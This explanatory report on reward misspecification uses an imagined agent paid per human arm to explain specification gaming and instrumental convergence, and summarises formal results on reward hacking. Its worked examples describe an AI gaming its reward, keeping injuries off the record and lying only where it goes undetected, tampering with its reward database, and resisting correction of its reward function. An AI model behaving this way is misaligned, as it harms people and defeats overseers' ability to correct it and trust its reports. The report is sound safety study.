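# A reward for acquiring human arms: literal reward specifications and instrumental convergence

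## The arms example and the ideas it needs

The arms example is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions to bring something about, receives one point for each human arm it acquires. Its designers run a transplant programme and wanted arms from consenting donors for patients who have lost their own, but they programmed the agent to count only the arms. Nobody has built such an agent. A similar example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns the whole earth into paperclip factories, which the philosopher Bostrom (2003) imagined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Examples like these are not forecasts, and they give an agent one odd goal so that the consequences are easy to follow.

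Suppose the agent has an email account, a budget and permission to book couriers. Its score rises by one each time a storage facility logs an arm under its account. The log doesn't record whether the donor consented or whether the arm ever reached a patient.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a future system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The fastest way to find a cure is to run enormous drug trials, so the system gives cancer to everyone alive. As in the arms example, the request is benevolent, and the problem is what it leaves out.

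The arms example raises two questions. Why might the highest-scoring way of acquiring arms be a terrible one? And why would an agent built only to acquire arms also seek money, access to other people's systems and its own continued operation? These questions are easy to confuse but have different answers, and separating them requires a few terms.

### Reward, policy and the learning loop

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and designers train or build the agent to make that number large. A state is the situation at a given moment, including whatever in the agent's surroundings bears on its choices. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, going round a loop many times. One turn of the loop for the arms agent might run like this:

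1. State: it is Monday, one courier is free, and the agent has not yet written to the hospital in the next town.
2. Action: the policy selects "write to the hospital" over "wait".
3. Reward: the hospital sends an arm, the facility logs it, and the agent receives 1. Had nothing arrived, the reward would have been 0.
4. Update: the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that writing to a hospital becomes more likely in similar situations.

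The update can be very simple arithmetic. Let the agent keep an estimate of how many points each action brings, and correct it after every try:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

If the old estimate for writing to a hospital was 0.2 and the reward is 1, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. The 0.1 is a step size, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. A failure on the next try would lower the estimate to about 0.25. The formula treats the reward of 1 the same way whether the arm came from a willing donor or from a consignment meant for someone else.

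This version looks only one step ahead. Most agents in the theory try to maximise expected total reward, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, averaged over the ways the run could turn out, with each weighted by its probability. Such an agent would choose a gamble with an even chance of three arms or none over a certain delivery of one arm, because the gamble has an expected reward of 1.5 and the delivery has an expected reward of 1. Designers often add a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, an arm that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

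Because the agent aims to maximize total reward, its best available action can be one that earns no reward itself. Suppose the agent can collect one arm a week through existing channels, or spend ten weeks building a donor registry and then collect two a week. Without discounting, the two plans tie at twenty weeks. If the run lasts fifteen weeks, building the registry yields fewer arms (10 against 15). If it lasts a year, building the registry yields more (84 against 52). The reward function has no term for registries, so the agent builds one only for the extra arms it can collect later.

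The arms example assumes that training, or a programmer, has produced an agent that chooses whatever brings in the most arms. Training does not guarantee this, because a learning algorithm uses rewards to adjust a policy, and the resulting policy may aim at something else that happened to earn reward during training.

### What the designers wanted and what they measured

The intended goal is what the designers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. Here the goal is roughly that patients on the waiting list get working arms from people who agreed to give them, and that nobody else comes to harm. A proxy reward is the measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal, in this case the number of arms in the log.

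The designers had an ordinary reason to settle for the proxy. A facility can count arms on the day they arrive, whereas a patient may need months to regain the use of a hand, and the outcome depends on surgeons and physiotherapists the agent never deals with. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) notes that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what people want from an agent, so they frequently end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies". The post adds that this often works well. It would probably work here for a while, because as long as the agent can only send polite requests to hospitals, a longer log most likely does mean more patients with new arms.

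*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes three ways a proxy can go wrong, using a classification from earlier work. Misweighting means that the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, as it would if the designers subtracted too few points for harm to donors. Ontological misspecification means that the proxy uses a different property to represent the same concept, as when an arm in cold storage stands for a patient who can hold a cup. Scope misspecification means that the proxy measures the right thing over too small a domain, for instance by checking consent only at hospitals in the programme's home country. The arms reward as stated is ontologically misspecified. Designers who patched it with a penalty or a consent check would also have to get the size of the penalty and the scope of the check right.

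When an agent exploits a gap of this sort, researchers call it specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, writing for the AI company DeepMind in *Specification gaming* (2020), define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and hands in right answers without learning the material. They also cite the older story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. A mild case for the arms agent would be to outbid other hospitals for arms already promised to their patients, which would fill its log without giving any additional person an arm.

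Behavior must meet both halves of the definition to count as gaming. An agent that acquires no arms has simply failed. An agent that acquires them in a way nobody foresaw may have done what its designers hoped, for example by noticing that two donor registries have never compared their records. Krakovna and colleagues put welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum. Their welcome example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which astonished human experts. They concede that they have no objective way to tell welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Both come from the same ability to find unexpected solutions, and for someone who builds learning algorithms, a loophole that the agent finds is even a good sign. They attribute the unwelcome surprises to faulty reward design, which is a separate task from algorithm design. Reward design becomes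 more important as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find intricate solutions that a weak one would miss.

Reward hacking is specification gaming where the objective is a reward or score. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming when developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. They note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including after training. The broader sense suits the arms example, which does not depend on whether the agent is still learning.

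The fault may lie in the environment rather than the scoring rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints. An agent that outbids other hospitals exploits the reward signal, since the rule awards a point for each of those arms. Suppose instead that the facility's scanner accepts the same label twice, and the agent pays a courier to carry one arm in and out of the building all day. The rule "one point per arm acquired" was never meant to reward repeat scans of one arm, and the sensible repair is to fix the scanner. The paper calls the boundary between the two categories fuzzy, because the rewards and the environment together specify the task.

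In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that produces the reward instead of what the reward was meant to measure. The arms agent would be tampering if it broke into the facility's database and typed in a larger number. Tampering is possible because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, every task specification exists physically, as a file on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and an agent that acts in the real world may be able to reach it.

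### Final goals, instrumental goals and two different answers

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. For the arms agent, acquiring arms is the final goal, and everything else, including the courier bookings, the registry and the money, is instrumental. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would still pursue a goal that no longer helped with another. If couriers became free, for example, the agent would have no further reason to protect its courier budget.

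Neither term implies a feeling. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that we would not normally say a person has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes serves many of that person's goals by averting trouble. He treats survival in the same way. An artificial agent may place no final value on its own existence and still have reason to keep running, because it can do more for a future goal if it is still running. An agent rewarded for acquiring arms, for example, cannot acquire more after it stops.

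His instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with many different final goals would share some instrumental goals. Thorstad finds two claims in it. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue them. Thorstad writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The example is set up so that the arms agent has no such competing values.

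In these terms, the two puzzles have different explanations. The best-scoring way of getting arms may be terrible because the proxy reward omits things that the intended goal includes, and a different rule would omit different things. Money, access and continued operation are worth having because the agent pursues a goal over time in a world where means are useful, which was already true of the donor registry. If the reward were for vaccinated children or restored paintings instead of arms, the gap between proxy and intention would be completely different, but the budget would be just as useful.

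Each can also occur alone. The scanner trick is specification gaming by an agent that gains no power over anybody. The boat-racing program in OpenAI's post is another example, since it circled a lagoon to collect points and never finished the race. Conversely, even if the designers specified the intended goal perfectly, the agent would still do better with a larger budget and access to donor registries, and it would still help no patients if someone switched it off. The subtitle of *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* likewise describes instrumental goals as structural features to manage and not as failures to eliminate.

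*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) agrees that some subgoals, such as self-preservation, would help with almost any goal. But it also argues that the risk from dangerous instrumental goals would be minimal if designers could specify the safety goal perfectly, and that attempts to avoid the danger lead back to the problem of specifying goals. These claims can both be true, because a perfect specification would remove most of the danger without removing the instrumental goal. Money would be just as useful to the agent, but the specification would also cover the people it might hurt in getting money, so it would apply for a larger budget instead of stealing one.

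Not every flaw in a reward leads to disaster. Thorstad gives the example of a system that sets slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goal is, strictly speaking, undesirable, but it isn't worth worrying about. The arms example is worrying because it combines a large omission in the reward with an agent that can acquire the means to act on it. If the designers notice their mistake in the first week and decide to rewrite the reward function, the agent will end up with fewer arms than it would under the existing one. An agent able to foresee this has an instrumental reason to prevent the correction, even if the error would otherwise be easy to fix, just as Bostrom's paperclip machine would resist any attempt to alter its goal.

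## How maximising a count goes wrong, worked through with numbers

The arms agent is imaginary and so are all its figures, but a few numbers help to show how far a count can drift from the intended goal. Suppose the designers managed to write down what they wanted. They count the patients who receive a working arm and subtract 100 for each person injured along the way:

intended value = patients helped − 100 × people injured

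The figure of 100 is a moral judgement, and someone else might choose 20 or 1,000. The agent never receives this formula, and its reward is still one point per arm. It can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Arms acquired (the agent's score) | Patients helped | People injured | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask consenting donors | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Buy arms of unclear origin | 300 | 0 | 30 | −3,000 |
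| Take arms from living people | 5,000 | 0 | 2,500 | −250,000 |

Every donated arm goes to a patient, so asking donors scores 40 on both measures. The dealers who sell arms of unclear origin injure 30 people to get them, and no surgeon will transplant an arm without papers. If the agent takes arms from living people, it gets two from each of 2,500 victims, and all 5,000 arms stay in storage.

An agent that maximises its score takes arms from living people, because that policy scores 5,000 and the others score 300 and 40. The policies rank in the opposite order by intended value. Designers who tested the agent while it could only write to donors would have found nothing wrong, because the score and the intended value were both 40. The two measures differ only once the agent can deal with traffickers or use force.

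### Why an omitted consideration counts as zero

The reward function doesn't mention injuries. A person who received the same instruction would assume that the usual limits apply, but a maximiser works only with the terms in its score. Here is that score, set out so that it can be compared with the intended value:

score = 1 × arms + 0 × patients helped + 0 × people injured

Leaving a term out of the reward gives every policy the same total as multiplying that term by zero, so the agent makes the same choice either way. When injuries have a weight of zero, no number of them can outweigh even one arm. The agent would choose a policy that brings in 5,001 arms and injures a million people over the policy that brings in 5,000 and injures 2,500. It also gains nothing from harm itself, so it has no reason to pick the more harmful of two policies that yield the same number of arms.

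The agent hurts people because taking their arms raises its score, not merely because it is indifferent to injury. Each victim yields two arms, so the score from taking arms is 2 × victims, and the best number of victims is the largest the agent can reach. In the intended value, each victim subtracts 100, so the best number is zero. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) states the general rule that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimises it will often set the others to extreme values. This does not always happen, because the agent has no reason to change a variable unconnected to the count, such as the colour of its storage boxes.

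The classic illustration is King Midas, whose wish gave gold a positive weight and everything else a weight of zero. In Russell's retelling in *Human Compatible* (2019), the king's food, drink and family all turned to gold, and he died in misery and starvation. In an interview for *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell suggested that Midas really wanted to turn only a few chosen objects to gold, by pointing at them and saying a magic word.

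Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Russell takes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, illustrates a slightly different fault. The apprentice orders a broom to fetch water but doesn't say how much, and he doesn't know how to make it stop. He wanted only a limited amount of water, just as the transplant programme needs only a limited number of arms. If 40 patients need an arm, the forty-first arm helps nobody, but it still raises the agent's score by one.

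Russell's cancer case, in which a system gives everyone tumours to speed up its drug trials, shows that a noble goal does not prevent harm. Speed is a reasonable aim, because cancer kills someone every 3.5 seconds, or about 25,000 people a day. The imagined system reads the whole biomedical literature and proposes millions of untested compounds within hours, then induces the tumours within weeks. Its objective counts only the time until a cure and gives no weight to the health of the people in the trials, whom the cure was meant to save.

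Designers might well remember to protect trial subjects, but they would be less likely to think of protecting the oxygen in the atmosphere. In another of Russell's cases, a system that has to reverse the acidification of the oceans invents a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry, but the reaction uses up a quarter of that oxygen. Conn similarly imagines a household robot that has to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat, because its task takes account of nutritional value but not sentimental value.

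Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, also discusses King Midas in his book *God AI*. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt that Live Science published in December 2026, describes the danger of giving an advanced AI a poorly thought-out prompt. A prompt differs from a reward function because a user types it into a finished system, which may be able to work out what the user meant.

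Thorstad tried the cancer request on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best available. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that nobody should assume a superintelligent system would need its goals given as such crude instructions. His test is good evidence against stories in which a machine misunderstands a request, but weaker evidence about a machine built to maximise a number. Such a machine could explain what the request was meant to achieve and still score highest by ignoring it.

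### Adding a penalty for injuries

The designers of the arms agent could respond by charging for harm. Suppose they subtract 10 points for every injury that appears in an official record:

patched score = arms − 10 × recorded injuries

At first, the record includes every injury. Asking donors still earns 40. Buying arms of unclear origin earns 300 − 10 × 30 = 0, and taking arms from living people earns 5,000 − 10 × 2,500 = −20,000. The agent now asks donors, as the designers hoped.

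The penalty of 10 is only a tenth of the 100 in the intended value, but it works because it only has to rank the right policy first. A smaller penalty can fail. With a penalty of 1, taking arms from living people would score highest, with 2,500 points. With a penalty of 5, the agent would buy from dealers and earn 150. Asking donors scores highest only when the penalty exceeds about 8.7, and this threshold depends on the market. If the dealers could supply 600 arms for the same 30 injuries, buying would earn 300 points with a penalty of 10, and the designers would need a penalty of almost 19. To choose a safe penalty, they have to know what the agent will be able to do.

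Now suppose the agent finds a fourth policy, which is to take arms from 2,000 people in places where nobody files injury reports. Working out of sight is slower, so it acquires 4,000 arms instead of 5,000.

| Policy | Arms | People injured | Injuries on record | Patched score | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask consenting donors | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Buy arms of unclear origin | 300 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −3,000 |
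| Take arms openly | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | −20,000 | −250,000 |
| Take arms and keep injuries off the record | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 | −200,000 |

Hidden taking wins by a hundred to one over asking donors. The agent gives up 1,000 arms for the sake of secrecy and could afford to give up far more, because even 41 arms with a clean record would beat the donors' 40. (If it filed reports as usual and then deleted them from the database, it would be tampering with its reward.)

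Raising the penalty has no effect if no injuries are recorded, because the total penalty is still zero. If a fraction f of the 2,000 injuries is recorded, hidden taking earns 4,000 − 20,000 × f points, which falls below 40 once f passes about 20%. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 points per injury lowers that threshold to about 2%. But it also gives the agent more reason to hide injuries, because each one it hides now saves it 100 points instead of 10.

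Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, makes the same point about lying in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He argues that a negative reward for lying is the same thing as a negative reward for getting caught lying, because the penalty can only apply when someone catches the AI. Yet the first seems like a good idea and the second a bad one. In the arms example, the designers penalised injury reports while thinking they were penalising injuries.

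How much this matters depends on how well the agent can predict which lies will be detected. Suppose a lie gains it 1 point and getting caught loses it 10. If it can't tell which lies will be detected, honesty scores better on average once the detection rate is above 10%. An agent that can tell will lie whenever it is safe, so the same penalty may only make it selective about when it lies.

The patch also removes the evidence that would have alerted anyone to the harm. The number of victims falls by a fifth, but the designers now see 4,000 arms and no injury reports. Under the original reward, they would have seen 2,500 reports and presumably shut the project down.

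Patching sometimes works. Russell describes a passenger who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and the car does 180 miles per hour. The passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, so it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic and perhaps pushes other cars aside. After enough additions, the car drives roughly like a skilled human in a bit of a hurry. Russell thinks this can work for driving because the effects are local and today's cars are not very intelligent. Engineers can anticipate many of the failures and find others in simulators, or over millions of test miles with professional drivers ready to take over. He writes that a superintelligent system with a global impact has no simulators, and that there is no chance to try again after a failure.

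Patching by trial and error works only if the designers survive each failure, notice it and can still change the system. Russell jokes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that our third wish to a genie is always to undo the first two. Withdrawing a bad reward function would not give 2,500 people their arms back.

### What counts as acquiring an arm

A penalty addresses something the reward left out. The count itself can also be flawed, because "one point for every arm acquired" has at least three readings, and they reward different behaviour.

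Suppose the agent earns a point each time it acquires an arm. It can then borrow one arm from a hospital, return it and borrow it again. At 20 rounds a day it earns 7,300 points a year, more than it would get by taking 5,000 arms from living people, and nobody loses or receives an arm. Better scanners would not help, because every round is a real acquisition, correctly counted. The designers could subtract a point whenever an arm leaves the agent's possession, so that each round adds up to zero. The total for a whole run would then depend only on the arms the agent still has at the end, so the designers would in effect be rewarding it for holding arms.

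A reward for each arm held encourages hoarding. A transplant helps a patient but takes an arm out of storage, so the agent loses a point. The effect is stronger if the agent earns a point per arm per day. Forty donated arms earn it 14,600 points if it keeps them for a year, but only 40 if it passes them to surgeons after a day. The agent would keep them long after they had stopped being useful to a patient. Under this reading, even the donor policy, which was harmless before, deprives patients of the arms that donors meant for them.

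If the agent earns a point for every human arm in existence, moving an arm from a person to a freezer leaves the total unchanged, so the agent no longer has a reason to take arms from people. It has no reason to arrange transplants either, since these also only move arms. The best way to raise the total is to bring about more people, most of whom will have two arms. How those people live affects the score only if it changes the number of arms.

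The designers would also have to define an arm. If laboratory-grown tissue counts, the tissue in one four-kilogram arm would make a thousand four-gram arms, each scoring as much as the large one. *Edge instantiation* describes this effect with smiles. A system that maximises the number of smiles ends up making the tiniest things that still count as smiling faces. The paper argues that ambiguity is only part of the problem. A system that chose at random among everything that fits the word "smile" might well produce something ordinary, but the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the definition. A definition that works in conversation, where people choose typical examples, may therefore fail as a target for a maximiser.

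### When literal maximisation is harmless

Some agents can pursue a count literally without hurting anyone. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, the program learns to lose with superhuman skill. Pursuing the reward literally is safe in both cases, because the program can only make legal moves and people care only about the result of the game.

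In *If We Succeed*, Russell states the condition more generally. Giving a machine a fixed objective is reasonable when people can completely and correctly specify everything relevant within the machine's scope of action. Artificial puzzles and games may meet this condition, but medical recommendations do not, because the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospital systems and taxpayers all matter, and nobody knows them all at the outset. Whether an objective meets the condition also depends on what the machine can do. An arms agent that can only write to consenting donors is harmless under the unpatched reward, but once it can buy from dealers, the same reward leads it to a policy worth −3,000.

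Weak search can protect people too. Suppose one plan in a thousand involves taking arms by force, and the agent samples plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. If it samples ten plans, the chance of finding a violent one is about 1%. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The reward function is equally bad in every case, so the designers could infer little about a stronger agent from a weaker one's safe record. Wiener wrote in 1964, in a passage Russell quotes, that "human impotence has shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly".

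A simple system can still do damage if it reaches enough people. Russell's example is the software that selects content on social media to maximise clicks. He says it isn't particularly intelligent but influences billions of users, and argues that it learns to make their preferences more extreme because people with extreme views click more predictably. He also blames it for a resurgence of fascism, which is much harder to establish than his narrower point that wide reach can make up for limited intelligence.

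*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* uses a factory AI that makes widgets to test whether a modest target is safer than a maximum. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient methods 15 and innovative ones 30, while dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000. An AI whose goal is to make as many widgets as possible has a reason to dominate the industry, but one whose goal is to make exactly 15 can apparently just use efficient methods, so Russell's rule about extreme values doesn't obviously apply to it.

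The difficulty is chance. Suppose the arms agent's reward is −(arms − 40)², which is highest at exactly 40 arms. On average it receives:

expected score = −(variance of arms) − (average number of arms − 40)²

Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average. If asking donors brings in 35 or 45 arms with equal probability, the average matches the target of 40, but the variance is 25, so the expected score is −25. Guaranteeing 40 arms would score 0. The agent therefore has a reason to build up reserves, control its suppliers and deal with anyone who might disrupt deliveries. It can gain at most 25 points this way, whereas an agent with no target can always gain more by acquiring more arms. A penalty for interfering with other people could easily outweigh 25 points, but this reward contains no such penalty, so the agent would pursue even a tiny improvement.

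The designers could instead choose a count closer to the intended goal, such as one point for each patient who receives a working arm. Asking donors would then earn 40. Buying arms of unclear origin and taking arms from living people would both earn nothing, because neither helps a patient. Of these three policies, the right one earns the most, even without a penalty for injuries. But if the agent could also take 500 arms from 250 living people and have them transplanted into 500 patients, it would earn 500 points, while the intended value would be 500 − 25,000 = −24,500. The new count matches the intended goal only as long as the agent can't help patients by injuring others. Researchers have proved some results about whether any simplified reward can stay reliable across everything an agent might do.

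## What has been proved about imperfect rewards

Rewarding the agent for patients helped instead of arms acquired still left one violent policy with a high score. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked whether any proxy reward is safe to optimise if it differs from the true reward, which captures the intended goal completely. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of the proxy and lowers that of the true reward. The pair is unhackable if no change of policy does this.

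### Proxies that never rank two policies wrongly

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner when clean. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Any change that raises this proxy reward adds at least one of the two rewarded rooms, and the owner can lose at most the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room gained.

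A proxy can also give equal reward to things of different value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a reward of 1 for each is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward fails, because the attic and the bedroom together earn 2 and are worth 2.5, while the kitchen earns 1 and is worth 3. As a rough rule, leaving things out is harmless as long as everything left out matters less in total than any one thing included. The arms count breaks this rule because it leaves out injuries, and one injury cancels out the value of a hundred transplants.

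This robot follows a fixed list of rooms. Many learning agents instead choose partly at random, and for them almost no proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues considered all stochastic policies, which give each action a probability, in environments with finitely many states and actions. They proved that a pair of rewards is unhackable over this set only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy the same total, so an agent can learn nothing from it. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, so it makes no difference which one the agent maximises.

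A small example shows why randomness matters. Suppose a robot cleans one room a day. Cleaning the attic is worth 0 to the owner, the bedroom 1 and the kitchen 3, while the proxy rewards for the same rooms are 0, 1 and 2. Both rank the kitchen first and the attic last, so they give the same ranking of robots that always clean the same room. Now suppose the robot chooses the kitchen with a probability of 45% and the attic otherwise. Its average proxy reward is 0.9 a day, and the average value to the owner is 1.35. If training moves the robot to the bedroom every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the value to the owner falls to 1. This happens because the bedroom is halfway between the attic and the kitchen on the proxy's scale but only a third of the way on the owner's. Whenever those fractions differ, there is some mixture of attic and kitchen that is better than the bedroom on one scale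 and worse on the other.

The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum. Each action in each state contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy takes it, with later occasions discounted. Stochastic policies can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless the totals for two rewards rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one total and lowers the other.

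The theorem applies even if designers consider only policies that score well, expecting training to discard the rest. It holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best score, and also for policies that are nearly deterministic.

That result no longer applies if the agent has only a finite list of policies, as when it must always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually change the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. Just before the first reversal, the two policies must tie, and a reward that ties them doesn't put them in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line, which excludes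 only unusual cases. The larger difficulty for designers is that the theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that they can measure it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also derives the main theorem from a broader one about mistaken predictions. An agent may have exactly the right reward but plan with a slightly wrong model of how the world responds. If its policies can vary freely, the model will rank some pair of them in the wrong order, unless the model is trivial or gets the whole ranking right. These errors are limited in size when the model is accurate and the agent looks only a short way ahead.

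### What happens to the features a reward leaves out

In the cleaning example, leaving out the kitchen did no harm partly because cleaning one room didn't dirty another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a world where limited resources force the agent to give up some of one feature to get more of another. The state has L features, and a person wants more of each, but the proxy reward depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L.

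One of their examples is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The squares of the four features can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. To make the arithmetic easy, this report adds the starting values below and the assumption that no feature can fall below zero.

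| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16. As long as diversity is above its minimum, the system can lower it a little and use the freed attention to raise revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this kind of optimisation settles, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. They remark that this is not surprising and may not be a bad outcome. If the system had started with all four features at 1 and plenty of attention to spare, utility would have risen from 4 to 14.1.

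Whether the person ends up worse off therefore depends on the starting point, how low the omitted features can go and the rate at which they are traded for the rewarded ones. In the table, the first units of revenue reduce well-being a little and the last ones reduce it a lot. If each unit of revenue always reduced well-being by one unit, their sum would never change and the person would lose nothing. The main theorem requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below any chosen level of utility. Diminishing returns and increasingly large trade-offs are enough to ensure this. Under that condition, for any chosen level of utility, full optimisation ends below it if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

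This result gives conditions under which optimisers push neglected variables to extremes, as Russell remarked they often do. The arms case fits those conditions fairly well, because taking an arm by force reduces somebody's health, and health can fall a very long way. But the theorem describes an agent that optimises one fixed proxy to the end. An agent that stopped partway would have done some good, and an agent might also do some good if people revised its proxy as they saw features running low.

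### Paying for a means as if it were the end

A proxy reward can leave nothing out and still fail badly if it rewards a step toward the goal. The arms reward has this flaw too, because arms are only a means to restoring patients. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state with zero reward, and at each step it has only a small chance ε of moving to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

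In the transplant programme, the common state could be waiting for a donor who matches a patient, the instrumental state an arm in cold storage, and the terminal goal a successful operation. Suppose M is 100, ε is 1 in 100, and each step takes one day. A full round then takes 102 days on average, with 100 days of waiting, one of storage and one for the operation. It yields 100 − 1 = 99 points, or about 0.97 a day.

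Suppose the proxy gives 5 points for each day an arm is in storage instead of subtracting 1, and otherwise matches the true reward. Completing rounds earns (5 + 100) / 102, or about 1.03 a day. Leaving the arm in storage earns 5 a day, so the agent never releases it. This policy earns −1 a day under the true reward, the lowest average possible. An operation still earns 20 times as much as a day of storage under the proxy, but the agent can collect the storage reward every day.

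Marklund and colleagues define the confusion exactly. The value of a state measures how much reward an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible, compared with its long-run average. A proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is above 0 and at most 1. They proved that for any fixed minimum β, however small, maximising the proxy produces the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough. The order of these choices matters. In an environment with fixed numbers, a small enough confusion can be harmless. With the figures above, a storage payment of half a point a day would not stop the agent from completing rounds, and the threshold is about 1.

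An environment is sensitive to this mistake when it has both states with high reward that an agent can't visit often, like the operation, and states with high value but well below average reward that it can visit often, like the storage room. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in more complex settings. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, an early step towards recovery. Since a cured patient needs no more sessions, the therapist could earn the most reward by repeating this exercise forever.

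Designers may introduce the confusion by hand, to give an agent more frequent feedback. It can also arise when a reward is learned from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste of vegetables but want to be healthy. A common method of reward learning assumes that people compare only the rewards in the short stretches of behaviour they see. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method can learn value instead of reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that in one simplified case, with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

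### Rewarding progress without rewarding cycles

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to reward progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains it with the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its destination. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do so indefinitely.

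The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay for changes in it:

extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1, meaning no discounting, and the potential rises by 3 with each step forward. The bicycle then gains 3 extra points for going forward and loses 3 for going back, so the round trip still loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added anything.

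The same cancellation happens on any route. Going from state A to B to C adds Φ(B) − Φ(A) and then Φ(C) − Φ(B), for a total of Φ(C) − Φ(A). A cycle ends where it began, so its extra reward is zero. With discounting, the extra reward over an endless run is −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the shaped reward is equivalent to the original in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Without discounting, this holds only if every run ends at the same potential.

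In the storage room, the formula would give the agent 5 points when an arm arrives and subtract them when it leaves. Keeping the arm for another day would bring no extra reward, so the agent would release it for the operation. Klassen suggests the value function as a good potential to approximate. Rewarding changes in value leaves the best policy unchanged and avoids the ruined behaviour that can result from rewarding an agent for being in a valuable state.

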